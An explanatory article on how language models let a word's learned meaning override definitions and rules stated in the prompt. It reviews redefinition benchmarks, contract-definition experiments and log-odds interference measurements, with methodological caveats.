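# Why language models may follow learned word meanings instead of rules stated in the prompt

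## How a stated rule and a learned prior can conflict

People steer large language models largely by putting rules in the prompt, such as a definition, a labelling policy, or a list of things an assistant may not do. Stating a rule does not guarantee that the model will apply it. A model can repeat a definition word for word and then answer using the meaning it learned for the word in training.

A contract can define a word more narrowly than people ordinarily use it. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an attached Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If another company starts trading under a confusingly similar name that is not in Exhibit A, ordinary usage suggests that the distributor must report it, but under the contract's definition the distributor does not have to. Wu and Xiao (2026)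 put this question to GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. The model answered correctly only when it was given the definition.

A *stated rule* is any rule, definition or policy written in the model's input. A *local definition* applies only within one document, task or conversation, and it is a *redefinition* if it gives a familiar word or symbol a different meaning. The *prior* is what a model tends to answer because of its training when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. GPT-5.6-terra's wrong answer fits its prior, but it can hardly count as ignoring a definition, because the prompt did not contain one. *Semantic override* is the more troubling error, in which the prompt contains the redefinition but the model still answers by the usual meaning.

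### Probabilities and priors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token (often the most probable one), appends it to the text and runs the model again. A rule in the prompt can affect the output only by changing these probabilities.

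A language model's prior sense of a word depends on its training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, in which "hospital" appears near "doctor" far more often than "forest" does. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes it towards answers that human raters preferred. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, point out that by the time a user supplies a definition of toxicity, the model has already trained on many documents and rated examples that discuss it. But the definition a user supplies depends on their policy, which may cover only attacks on people's identity or any disruptive behaviour in an online game.

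A prior can override even a calculation the model has just written out. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3 to decode a simple cipher that moves each letter one place along the alphabet. For "jogjefm", the model correctly worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l, which spell "infidel", but then gave the decoded word as "infield".

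The rule can appear in the *system prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions, or in a user's message. Chat software combines these into one long text, usually with the system prompt first, and uses special markers to show which is which. Experiments would have to test whether a rule influences the model more when it is in the system prompt.

Accuracy records only which answer came out on top. To see how close the contest was, researchers compare two answers by their *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

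ln(P(A) / P(B)) = ln P(A) − ln P(B)

Log odds are measured in *nats*, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Suppose a model gives "forest" a probability of 0.60 and "hospital" 0.03. The odds are 20 to 1 in favor of "forest", or about 3.0 nats (ln 20). If a change of wording doubles the probability of "hospital" to 0.06 while "forest" stays at 0.60, the odds fall to 10 to 1, or about 2.3 nats. "Forest" is still more likely, but its lead has shrunk by about 0.7 nats.

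### What it can mean to know a rule

Whether a model "knows" a rule depends on what it must be able to do with the rule. In the weakest sense, a model knows a rule if it can repeat it, which only requires copying when the rule is in the prompt.

Even a correct definition from memory is weak evidence that a model can use the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, of the generation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time both at producing an example to order and at editing one. They also misclassified just over a quarter of the examples they were given, where guessing would get half wrong. In one case, GPT-4o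 explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

A correct definition is much better evidence of understanding when it comes from a person than from a model, because people misunderstand concepts in few and systematic ways. Someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5 will define it that way and make the same mistake when writing one. Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this by treating an interpretation *f* of a concept as a function that assigns 1 to each relevant string it counts as valid and 0 to the others, with *f\** as the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation a human might hold that agrees with *f\** on those questions must be *f\**. Nothing guarantees this for the interpretations a model might have, so an exam that is enough to test a student's understanding may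 not be enough to test a model's.

Answering questions about a rule requires somewhat more, since the model has to draw at least one consequence from it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 write code to draw familiar objects upside down or rotated. As a check, they also asked for a straight line at the top of the canvas, which should move with the rest of the picture. For some drawings, GPT-4 passed this check but failed to turn the house or the penguin as instructed. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models still show a similar inconsistency. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), Ejaz, Peña and Herbold tested whether models could spot deliberately falsified definitions of technical terms. In some cases, the model identified the flaw in its written reasoning but still accepted the definition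 in its final verdict.

A model can also contain information that doesn't appear in any of its answers. Each layer of the network turns the text into activations, which are long lists of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through small models such as Llama-3-8B and trained a probe to tell them apart. The probe's predictions were best when it used activations from the middle layers.

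A probe's success should be interpreted carefully, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes scored well when the same answers could occur in both the training and test questions, but scored close to zero when every test answer was new to the probe.

A fact can also be present in a model without affecting the model's decision. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, that stop to ask the user a question when they should act. In four of five model families, measurements ruled out the explanation that the model had misread a clear request as ambiguous. In two families, the experimenters also pushed the model's internal signal for ambiguity strongly towards "unambiguous". This removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions in one family and none of 76 in the other.

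A model can have these abilities and still not apply the rule to a case. The *knowing-doing gap* is the difference between how often a model states or computes the right action and how often it takes that action. Researchers have measured it in bandit games, for instance, where a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) pairs each decision with separate factual questions about the same situation. In its results, the gap is the largest source of error for every strong system.

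*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) takes the share of cases in which a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, and subtracts the share in which it judges wrongly but acts correctly. On tasks that always required an external tool, the result was 42.6 percentage points for one large Qwen model and 2.0 for its *reasoning* version, which was trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Because the two kinds of mismatch cancel out when they are equally common, a model that often acts against its own judgement can still score zero.

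### What a sound test compares

Suppose a model has a redefinition in its prompt and gets 80 of 100 questions right. That number alone supports very little.

A test of whether models follow a stated rule also needs to ask the same questions without the rule. Casanova and colleagues had nine models label texts as toxic or not. Accuracy averaged 82.0% when the prompt included the dataset's own definition and 80.3% when it gave only the name of the task. A reader who saw only the first figure would credit the definition with much of the accuracy that the models' prior had already supplied.

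A wrong answer is also hard to interpret unless the tester has checked that the model understood the rule. Wu and colleagues do this with what they call a counterfactual comprehension check. For addition in base 9, they ask for the next whole number after a given one. The check works only if the stated rule and the usual rule give different answers. The number after 8 is written 10 in base 9 and 9 in base 10, but the number after 3 is 4 in both, so a correct reply there doesn't show which base the model used. If a model fails the check, its wrong sums may show only that it never adopted base 9. If it passes, it more probably went wrong in doing the addition in base 9, although the check is much easier than the task and Wu and colleagues describe their designs as heuristic.

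Unusual rules may also be harder to follow, regardless of the model's learned habits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that base 11 has one more digit to reason with than base 10. To attribute errors to the prior, a tester therefore needs a version of the task that removes the prior and keeps everything else the same.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tests how a word's usual meaning affects rule-following by swapping a single word. The prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The score is the lead of "forest" over "hospital" in nats. In the control, a word with weak associations, such as "class", replaces "doctor", and the two answers stay the same. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the lead was 8.03 nats with "doctor" and averaged 16.64 nats over six neutral words. The lead was therefore 8.61 nats smaller with the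 familiar word, a factor of about 5,500 in the odds. Wang calls this loss *interference*. Accuracy would not have revealed it, because a lead of 8.03 nats still favors "forest" by about 3,000 to 1. Wu and Xiao include invented words in their tests, which likewise have no usual meaning to compete with the rule.

All of this assumes that the answer key follows from the rule, and often it does not. In Wu and Xiao's study, one author checked 27 questions with model-drafted keys against their sources. The sources supported 10 keys. Fourteen questions were invalid or lacked enough support in the source, and three were borderline. One key treated a removal as mandatory when the contract only permitted it, and another question depended on a redacted exhibit. The sample leaned towards questions on which two screening models had disagreed, so it can't be used to estimate the defect rate for the whole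 set. But when a key is wrong, a model that applies the definition correctly is marked wrong, and the tester concludes that a learned prior overrode the rule when it may not have.

The keyed answer can also be correct but too easy to find. On 456 questions about a made-up vocabulary, Wu and Xiao tried a crude rule that picks the option sharing the most words with the definition. It found the keyed answer 69% of the time, compared with 7% when they shuffled the definitions among the terms. A model could therefore benefit from the definition by matching words, without applying the definition. On 180 questions from the same vocabulary that showed no such word-overlap cue, the source definition still raised one model's accuracy from 62% to 91%.

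### Counting what a definition fixes and what it breaks

Adding a rule changes answers in both directions, so Casanova and colleagues track two conditional probabilities. Their baseline is a *zero-shot* prompt, which has no worked examples, unlike a *few-shot* prompt, which has a handful.

Rescue rate = P(correct with the added instruction | wrong without it)

Corruption rate = P(wrong with the added instruction | correct without it)

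Take 100 invented questions, of which a model gets 70 right without a definition.

| | Right with definition | Wrong with definition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without definition | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong without definition | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The rescue rate is 12/30, or 40%, and the corruption rate is 10/70, about 14%. Accuracy rises only from 70% to 72%, so the definition seems to have done nothing, although it changed 22 answers. If *a* is the accuracy without the definition, *r* the rescue rate and *c* the corruption rate, the change in accuracy is (1 − *a*)*r* − *ac*. The more accurate the model already is, the more a given corruption rate lowers its accuracy. To keep accuracy from falling, the rescue rate must be about 2.3 times the corruption rate when the model starts at 70% accuracy, and nine times when it starts at 90%.

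Wu and Xiao got results very close to the invented table when they had DeepSeek V4 Flash explain each term from its own prior knowledge and then answer with that explanation in the prompt. Across 761 questions, adding the explanation corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct answers wrong, and accuracy went from 69.9% to 70.8%. Adding the source definition instead corrected 209 wrong answers and made 6 correct answers wrong.

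A high rescue rate (the share of earlier errors a model corrects) does not imply a low corruption rate (the share of earlier correct answers it gets wrong). Casanova and colleagues gave nine models a hate-speech definition that belonged to a different dataset. With that definition, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its earlier errors but got 21.0% of its earlier correct answers wrong, the highest corruption rate of the nine.

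Some rescues are also luck, since a model may answer differently when asked the same question again. DeepSeek V4 Flash's explanations in its own words rescued 86 of its 229 errors, or 38%. Wu and Xiao also sampled ten fresh answers to each of those 229 questions with no definition in the prompt, and the majority vote corrected 87.

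## Everyday words given a new meaning

An early test of redefinition came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks are unusual because models generally improve as developers add training text and parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks from 99 submissions. One winner, Redefine, has 1,244 items. In a typical item, the model reads an instruction to redefine π as 462, then chooses 4 or 3 as the first digit of π. Crowd workers who checked a sample agreed with the answer key every time.

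### Larger models did worse at first

McKenzie and colleagues counted the answer to which a model gave the higher probability, out of two, as its choice. They tested several series of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. The models within a series differ in size but were trained in much the same way. In every series, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest. The smallest models all beat chance (50%), but in more than half of the series the largest model did not.

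The proposed explanation is that a model draws on both its training and its prompt, and that larger models seem to rely more on their training. A larger model has learned more firmly that π begins with 3, so a single line redefining π is less likely to override what it learned.

The comparison may overstate how well the small models followed the redefinition, though. The digit 4 appears in the prompt, at the start of 462, so a model that tends to copy from its prompt could pick it without using the redefinition. If so, part of the decline came from larger models losing a habit of copying that happened to give the right answer.

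Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the same tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with more than four times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell with size and then recovered in the largest model. On Redefine, accuracy fell with each increase in size, from 71.5% with 1 billion parameters to 64.7% with 8 billion, 56.7% with 62 billion and 44.1% with 540 billion.

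Placing one worked example before the question stopped the decline. PaLM then scored between 64.8% and 69.1% at every size, and the largest model gained 25 points. The prompt had already included the redefinition without the example, so much of the largest model's error may have come from failing to recognise that the redefinition was meant literally. Still, 69% is a poor score on a task that people find trivial. The largest PaLM reached 71.4% when Wei and colleagues also had it write out its reasoning.

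### Redefined constants and units

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, extended the idea to 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and to units of measure, so that a minute might have 100 seconds. They tested 19 models, including some from the Llama 3, Mistral and Claude families. The new values ranged from plausible to absurd. For example, π became 4.5, 500 or −10, or took the value of another constant, such as Planck's constant. The easiest questions asked for the first digit of π, the next for π multiplied by 3, and the hardest for something like the surface area of the Earth.

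Stringli and colleagues called an answer *anchored* if it would have been correct before the redefinition but was wrong after it. On the hardest questions, when one constant took the value of a very different one, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave anchored answers 20% of the time, the 70-billion-parameter model 33% and the 405-billion-parameter model 53%. When the questions were multiple choice, with the usual answer among the options, the rates were 20%, 73% and 93%. They conclude that larger models reason less flexibly about redefined values.

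The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Each percentage is based on 15 questions, one per constant, so the difference between 53% and 33% is three answers. A model also can't anchor to the usual answer unless it can work that answer out. With the normal values, the smallest Llama solved 53% of the hardest questions and the largest solved 73%, so the smallest had fewer chances to anchor. After the redefinition, the larger models gave more correct answers as well as more anchored ones, because fewer of their answers fitted neither value.

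The hardest questions are also ambiguous. After π is redefined as Planck's constant, a model must use the new value in the formula 4πr² for its answer about the Earth's surface area to be scored as correct. But π does not appear in the question, and giving a symbol a new value does not change the size of the Earth. A model that answers with the real area may have understood the redefinition and treated it as irrelevant. A question about the energy in 8 grams of mass is similarly ambiguous after the speed of light is given a new value.

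The first-digit questions are mostly free of this ambiguity, so it is less likely to explain the errors there. After the same kind of swap, Mistral Large anchored on 10 of the 15 constants when it answered in its own words. But there was no longer a clear pattern by model size. The three Llama models, from smallest to largest, anchored on 3, 5 and 4 constants.

Some models refused to accept the redefinition. Refusals made up 56% of the smallest Llama's wrong free-form answers and about 1% of the largest one's. A few worked examples nearly eliminated these refusals. Worked examples also reduced anchoring more often than asking the model to reason step by step did, though the best and worst prompting methods differed by only 16 points for the average model. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering barely helped.

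### Newer models on the old questions

These results come from models that are now several generations old. In November 2026, Wu and Xiao reported results for three recent models on the original 1,244 Redefine items. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of the items, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%.

Training on these items is unlikely to explain the high scores, although the items have been public for years and could have been in the models' training data. When Wu and Xiao deleted the redefinition from each item, both OpenAI models gave the answer that fits the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so their answers depended on whether the redefinition was there.

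Newer models can still have this problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, failed about 460 items. Its score is lower than the smallest PaLM's, but the two are only loosely comparable because Wei and colleagues compared the probabilities of two fixed answers.

The 99.8% result comes from an easy case, because each item states the new meaning immediately before a short question. A program with redefined operators may require the model to keep applying the new meanings through many steps. A model can also answer correctly even though the usual meaning interferes, as happened when "doctor" meant "forest".

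### When the definition is missing

Most of Wu and Xiao's study concerns the opposite situation, where a text uses a word in a special sense but the model isn't given the definition. To control what the words meant, they invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms included familiar words with a new meaning, made-up words, and familiar words used as usual. Each question showed a term in use and offered four answers. The table shows the share of questions that two models got wrong without the definition.

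| Kind of term | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word, new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Familiar word, usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The bottom row shows roughly how hard the questions are when no word has a special meaning. The comparison with invented words, in the middle row, matters more. Invented words are at least as unfamiliar as redefined ones, and their definitions were also missing, yet GPT-6-astra made only about a third as many errors on them. This is likely because the model already knows a meaning for a familiar word but has to interpret an invented one from the surrounding text. However, the three groups contain different questions, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

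DeepSeek V4 Flash often repeated its mistakes when asked again. Its most probable answer was wrong on 229 synthetic questions, and on 93 of these (41%), all ten random samples taken afterwards gave the same wrong answer. The share was 44% for errors on redefined familiar words, 30% for invented words and 33% for words with their usual meaning. A majority vote over the ten samples left 65% of the errors on redefined words uncorrected.

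On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten samples were correct even though the first answer was wrong. If the first answer was the most probable one, the correct answer had a probability of at most one half, and ten correct samples in a row would occur on fewer than one in a thousand questions. Something besides the random sampling probably differed between the two runs. The 93 repeated errors are not in doubt, since all eleven answers agreed, but the first answer is an unreliable baseline for judging how much voting helps.

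If a model's confidence were lower when its answers were wrong, software could look up a definition whenever confidence was low. Wu and Xiao tested this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect warning signal scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. On 456 synthetic questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence scored 0.617, and disagreement among its ten samples scored 0.616. On redefined familiar words, where a warning would be most useful, the scores were 0.463 and 0.557. Neither is distinguishable from guessing on a sample of that size.

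Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash also got wrong 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, since good models would repeatedly and confidently give correct answers that were marked wrong. This is probably a minor factor for the synthetic questions, because two models checked 20 of the keys against the source and both supported 18.

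### Missing information is not disobedience

As with the "Trademarks" question in the previous section, none of these errors shows a model ignoring a rule. The usual sense of a word may well be the most reasonable reading of the passage the model received. That contract's reporting clause doesn't indicate the narrow definition, because its drafter expected readers to have the definitions too.

Software that answers questions about long documents often breaks this expectation because it gives the model only the passages that a search of the document returns. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages returned included the relevant definition. An answer could fit everything the model saw and still be wrong under the contract as a whole.

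The remedy depends on whether the model neglects a definition in its prompt or the definition is missing. If the model neglects its prompt, giving the prompt more weight should help. *Contrastive decoding* does this by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the supplied text and amplifying the difference. Wu and Xiao tested it with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,200 contract questions and found that it could not make up for missing definitions. With only the retrieved passages in the prompt, it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.9%. Adding selected definitions, with ordinary decoding, raised accuracy to 81.8%.

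Contracts usually capitalise defined terms, so a lawyer who saw "Trademarks" in an isolated clause would look for the missing definition. The multiple-choice format did not let the models do this or say that they could not tell. The experiments therefore do not show whether a model that could search the document or ask a question would avoid these errors.

### Where the definition comes from

As the previous section described, having the model define the term itself before answering failed as a remedy for DeepSeek V4 Flash, because its explanations made nearly as many right answers wrong as they corrected. Wu and Xiao compared such explanations with two texts that do contain the local meaning: the original definition and a paraphrase that a model drafted from the source. They repeated the comparison on glossaries from Reddit communities and on the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange,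 using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for both.

| Questions | No definition | Original definition | Paraphrase from source | Model's own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vocabulary (761) | 69.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 70.8% |
| Reddit glossary terms (851) | 65.7% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 61.6% |
| Exchange documentation (250) | 67.2% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% |

The original definition does best in every row. On the synthetic questions, its rescue rate was 91% and its corruption rate about 1%. The model's own explanation adds little on these questions, as expected, because it comes from the same prior that produced the errors. On the Reddit questions, the model's explanation made the results worse, correcting 82 answers but making 117 correct ones wrong.

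The paraphrases are less consistent. On the synthetic vocabulary they work almost as well as the original, but on Reddit they recover only about half of the improvement. A paraphrase can omit a condition needed to answer a question. The comparison on Reddit and the exchange documentation is somewhat biased against the paraphrases, because the models that wrote those questions had seen the original entries. The synthetic questions avoid this problem because their writer saw only examples of the terms in use.

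On the 180 synthetic questions without a word-matching cue, the original definition still helped, but the model's own explanation again lowered accuracy, from 61.7% to 54.4%. It corrected 15 wrong answers and made 28 correct answers wrong.

These results seem at odds with the 63.0% that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored on the Redefine items. The same model scored 93.2% on Reddit terms once it had the original entries, so its failures on Redefine can't mean that it generally ignores definitions. An instruction to treat π as 462 flatly contradicts something the model has learned, whereas a glossary entry describes how a real community uses a word, which may make the model more likely to follow it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

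### Definitions in real contracts

Supplying the definition helped much less in contracts than in the synthetic test. Wu and Xiao gave GPT-5.6-terra 1,500 questions based on CUAD, a public collection of commercial contracts. Without the definition, it got 320 wrong. Adding the definition in the contract's own wording corrected 163 of these (a rescue rate of 51%, compared with 91% in the synthetic test) but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones (a corruption rate of 7%, compared with 1%). Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.0%.

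The 157 errors that remained once the definition was in the prompt are evidence of semantic override only if the answer keys are right, and there are good reasons to doubt many of the keys. A model drafted the questions and keys from an extracted definition and one passage in which the term appears. When two other models checked 20 contract keys against excerpts from the sources, both supported the key in only 13 cases.

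The author's review of 27 questions, described in the previous section, is more worrying. Nine of the questions came from contracts. The source supported the answer key for two of these, did not support it for six, and was borderline for one. In one faulty question, the key listed rights to user guides and technical manuals as not granted, although the contract expressly granted rights to documentation. The review included a disproportionate share of disputed questions, so six in nine would greatly overestimate the defect rate for the whole set. The true rate is unknown, but even a fairly low one would matter. If one key in ten were wrong, a model that applied every definition perfectly would still appear to make about 150 errors in 1,500 questions.

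The way Wu and Xiao chose the questions may have made this worse. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer 6,529 contract questions without definitions, and rated a question as harder the less probability the model gave to the keyed answer. They then divided the questions into five groups by difficulty and drew 300 from each. The hardest group holds 8% of the questions but makes up 20% of the sample. A question with a wrong key will often be rated hard, because even a small model may give the correct answer a higher probability. Faulty questions could therefore be more common in the sample than in the full set. The selection also inflates the overall error rate. After weighting the groups by their real sizes, Wu and Xiao estimate that GPT-5.6-terra gets 13.2% of the questions wrong without definitions, compared with 21.3% in the sample.

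Incorrect answer keys could also account for some of the 83 broken answers. If a key wrongly follows the ordinary meaning of a term, a model that has not seen the definition will match the key, then be marked wrong once it applies the definition correctly. Other answers may have broken because the definition was incomplete, for example because it referred to "the products listed in Exhibit B" and Exhibit B was missing.

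Wu and Xiao had a model sort the 157 remaining errors by apparent cause. It attributed 53 to the usual meaning prevailing over the definition, 39 to defects in the question, 35 to a missed relation between parts of the text, and 15 to an insufficient definition. The other 15 had a different label or none. If the labels are right, semantic override caused about a third of the remaining errors, but the labels come from a model, and Wu and Xiao call the analysis inconclusive.

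A separate contract test suggests that legal wording is not the main obstacle. Its 671 questions are mainly about the definitions themselves. Accuracy was 77.2% without a definition, 90.3% with a paraphrase and 98.2% with the original wording, or about a dozen errors. These questions are probably easier, since the definition alone may settle many of them. In the larger set, a question can require the model to combine the definition with a clause, an exhibit or an exception elsewhere in the contract. The 157 errors show that adding a definition does not make answers to such questions reliable. However, because the answer keys were not verified and the prompts did not include the full contract, it is unclear how often GPT-5.6-terra read the definition and still answered by the usual meaning.

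## How a word's usual meaning still shifts the model's probabilities

A model can follow a redefinition and still give more probability to the answer that fits the word's usual meaning than it would if the word were unfamiliar. Wang measures this with a design based on the Stroop task from psychology, in which people see colour words and name the colour of the ink. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) describes how people respond more slowly and make more errors when the word and the ink conflict, as when "red" appears in blue ink. Wang borrows only the task's control, which keeps the possible answers the same and changes whether the word has a competing association, and does not assume that language models and people share a mechanism.

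### Working through one example

In the earlier example, the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest", which is the *target*. The usual meaning suggests "hospital", the *distractor*. The *margin* is the log-odds of the target against the distractor, so:

Interference = average margin with neutral words − margin with the familiar word

For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, the margins are as follows.

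| Word that the prompt defines as "forest" | Margin (nats) | Odds of "forest" against "hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 8.03 | about 3,070 to 1 |
| "class" | 16.78 | about 19 million to 1 |
| Average of six neutral words | 16.64 | about 17 million to 1 |

Interference changes the answer only if it is larger than the margin the model would have had with a neutral word. If that margin were 2 nats and the interference 3 nats, the model would favor the usual meaning by about 2.7 to 1.

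The "doctor" example, where interference divided the odds by about 5,500, is extreme. Averaged over all the redefinitions, interference in this model was 2.56 nats, which divides the odds by about 13.

### Interference across 176 redefinitions

Wang wrote 176 items in four families.

| Family | Example: word, new meaning, distractor | Items | Mean interference (nats) | Share of cases with interference |
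|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | small, big, tiny | 80 | 1.16 | 70% |
| Arbitrary | doctor, forest, hospital | 36 | 3.97 | 92% |
| Another sense or entity | jaguar, car, animal | 30 | 2.66 | 86% |
| Technical meaning | thread, process, sewing | 30 | 2.54 | 84% |

The last two families most resemble real documents, which tend to pick out one sense of a word and rarely give it an unrelated meaning. Interference in these families was smaller than for arbitrary redefinitions but still more than 2.5 nats, even though "jaguar" is already the name of a car.

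Each item appeared in four framings: as a rule of a game, a glossary entry, a convention in a technical document and a definition for one passage only. Wang ran them all on 11 open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which gave 7,744 measurements. Five were base models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, five were the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and the last was OLMo-1B.

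Average interference was positive in every model, from 1.31 nats in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 in the base Qwen2.5-7B. These averages mean that the familiar word reduced the target's odds by a factor of between about 4 and 15. The game rule produced the most interference (3.15 nats) and the technical document the least (1.75). However, about a fifth of the individual measurements showed no interference or showed the opposite effect.

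The result also depends little on how Wang scored answers of several tokens. The main score sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, and averaging them instead left all 11 model means positive.

The score can't show why "hospital" gains probability. The model may be partly applying the usual meaning of "doctor" instead of the definition. But "doctor" also appears twice in the prompt, and a word can make related words more likely just by being nearby. A prompt that mentioned "doctor" without redefining it, and asked about a neutral word, would help separate the two explanations.

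### Stronger associations and more interference

If the prior causes the interference, words with stronger usual associations should produce more of it. To measure association strength, Wang removed the definition and had the model continue "a word related to doctor is". The prior strength for that item is the log-probability of "hospital" minus that of "forest" under this prompt, in nats.

Wang then used a regression to estimate how much interference changes with each extra nat of prior strength. The slope was 0.086 with no other variables and 0.114 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.15) after controlling for differences such as word frequency, number of tokens, framing, model family and model size. With the controls, a prior that is 10 nats stronger therefore goes with about 1.1 nats more interference, or a further threefold drop in the odds. A statistical model that also allowed for differences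 among individual items and models gave the same slope with a much wider interval, from 0.01 to 0.21.

The slope varied by family:

| Family | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 0.202 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Technical meaning | 0.185 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| Another sense or entity | 0.150 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Antonym | 0.026 | −0.017 to 0.070 |

All of these slopes are far below 1, which suggests that a definition removes much of the prior's influence rather than just adding an opposing influence.

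For antonyms, the data show no clear relation between prior strength and interference, which may be due to the wording of the questions. Antonyms such as "small" and "big" are closely related, so asking for "a word related to small" could produce "big" even without a redefinition. Wang therefore asked for "a synonym of" the word in this family only. As a result, antonyms differ from the other items in both the type of word pair and the question wording, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Because antonyms make up 45% of the items, the overall slope understates the relation in the other three families.

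Even there, the regression shows a correlation across words and does not prove that the prior causes the interference. Words with strong associations may differ from other words in ways the controls miss.

### Model size and instruction tuning

In the same regression, instruction-tuned models had 0.74 nats less interference than base models, other things being equal. Larger models also had less interference. The coefficient for the logarithm of model size was −0.32, so if Wang used natural logarithms, each doubling in size was associated with a reduction of about 0.22 nats.

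The averages for individual models are less encouraging, because interference fell with size only in the instruction-tuned versions, from 2.58 to 1.72 nats in Qwen and from 2.56 to 1.31 in Gemma. In the base models it rose with size, from 2.31 to 2.71 in Qwen and from 1.67 to 2.33 in Gemma.

Instruction tuning helps mostly with antonyms. The table compares each base model with its instruction-tuned version and combines the other three families, weighted by number of items.

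| Model | Antonyms: base | Antonyms: tuned | Other families: base | Other families: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.46 | 1.69 | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.21 | 0.55 | 2.05 | 4.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.42 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.87 | 0.34 | 3.35 | 3.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.46 | −0.63 | 3.06 | 2.92 |

Interference fell in four of the five pairs on antonyms, but on everything else it rose in three and fell slightly in two. The regression coefficient can still be negative because it compares models at equal prior strength, and instruction tuning may change the prior too. Wang suggests that the "synonym of" question may trigger a routine for opposites that instruction-tuned models have learned, but did not test this. The coefficient therefore doesn't show that instruction tuning generally makes models better at setting aside a word's usual meaning.

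*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from three families on prompts that contain a false statement. When the statement was brief, the tuned models were much more likely to reject it and fall back on what they had learned in training. They remained easy to persuade when the same falsehood came in a credible passage. A redefinition is a stipulation and can't be false in the same way, but it is often just as brief, so tuned models may also fall back on the word's usual meaning.

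None of Wang's models has more than 9 billion parameters, and evidence from larger models comes from different tasks. *CogBattery* (2026) includes a text version of the Stroop task. When the word and the colour conflicted, the models' accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's dropped from 97.6% to 92.5%. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, accuracy dropped only 8.9 points more than people's did, and this larger drop appeared in four of nine models.

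*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested commercial models on word-sorting tasks that either agree or conflict with common associations, such as those between gender and careers. Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less likely to sort words as instructed when the task conflicted with the gender and career association. The effect was weaker in Gemini 2.5 Pro and minimal or undetectable in GPT-5. These results suggest that interference is smaller in some stronger models. However, neither study redefined words, and the commercial models are now more than a year old.

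### How activation patching works

Wang also used *activation patching* to look for where inside the smaller models the usual meaning has its effect. This method copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes.

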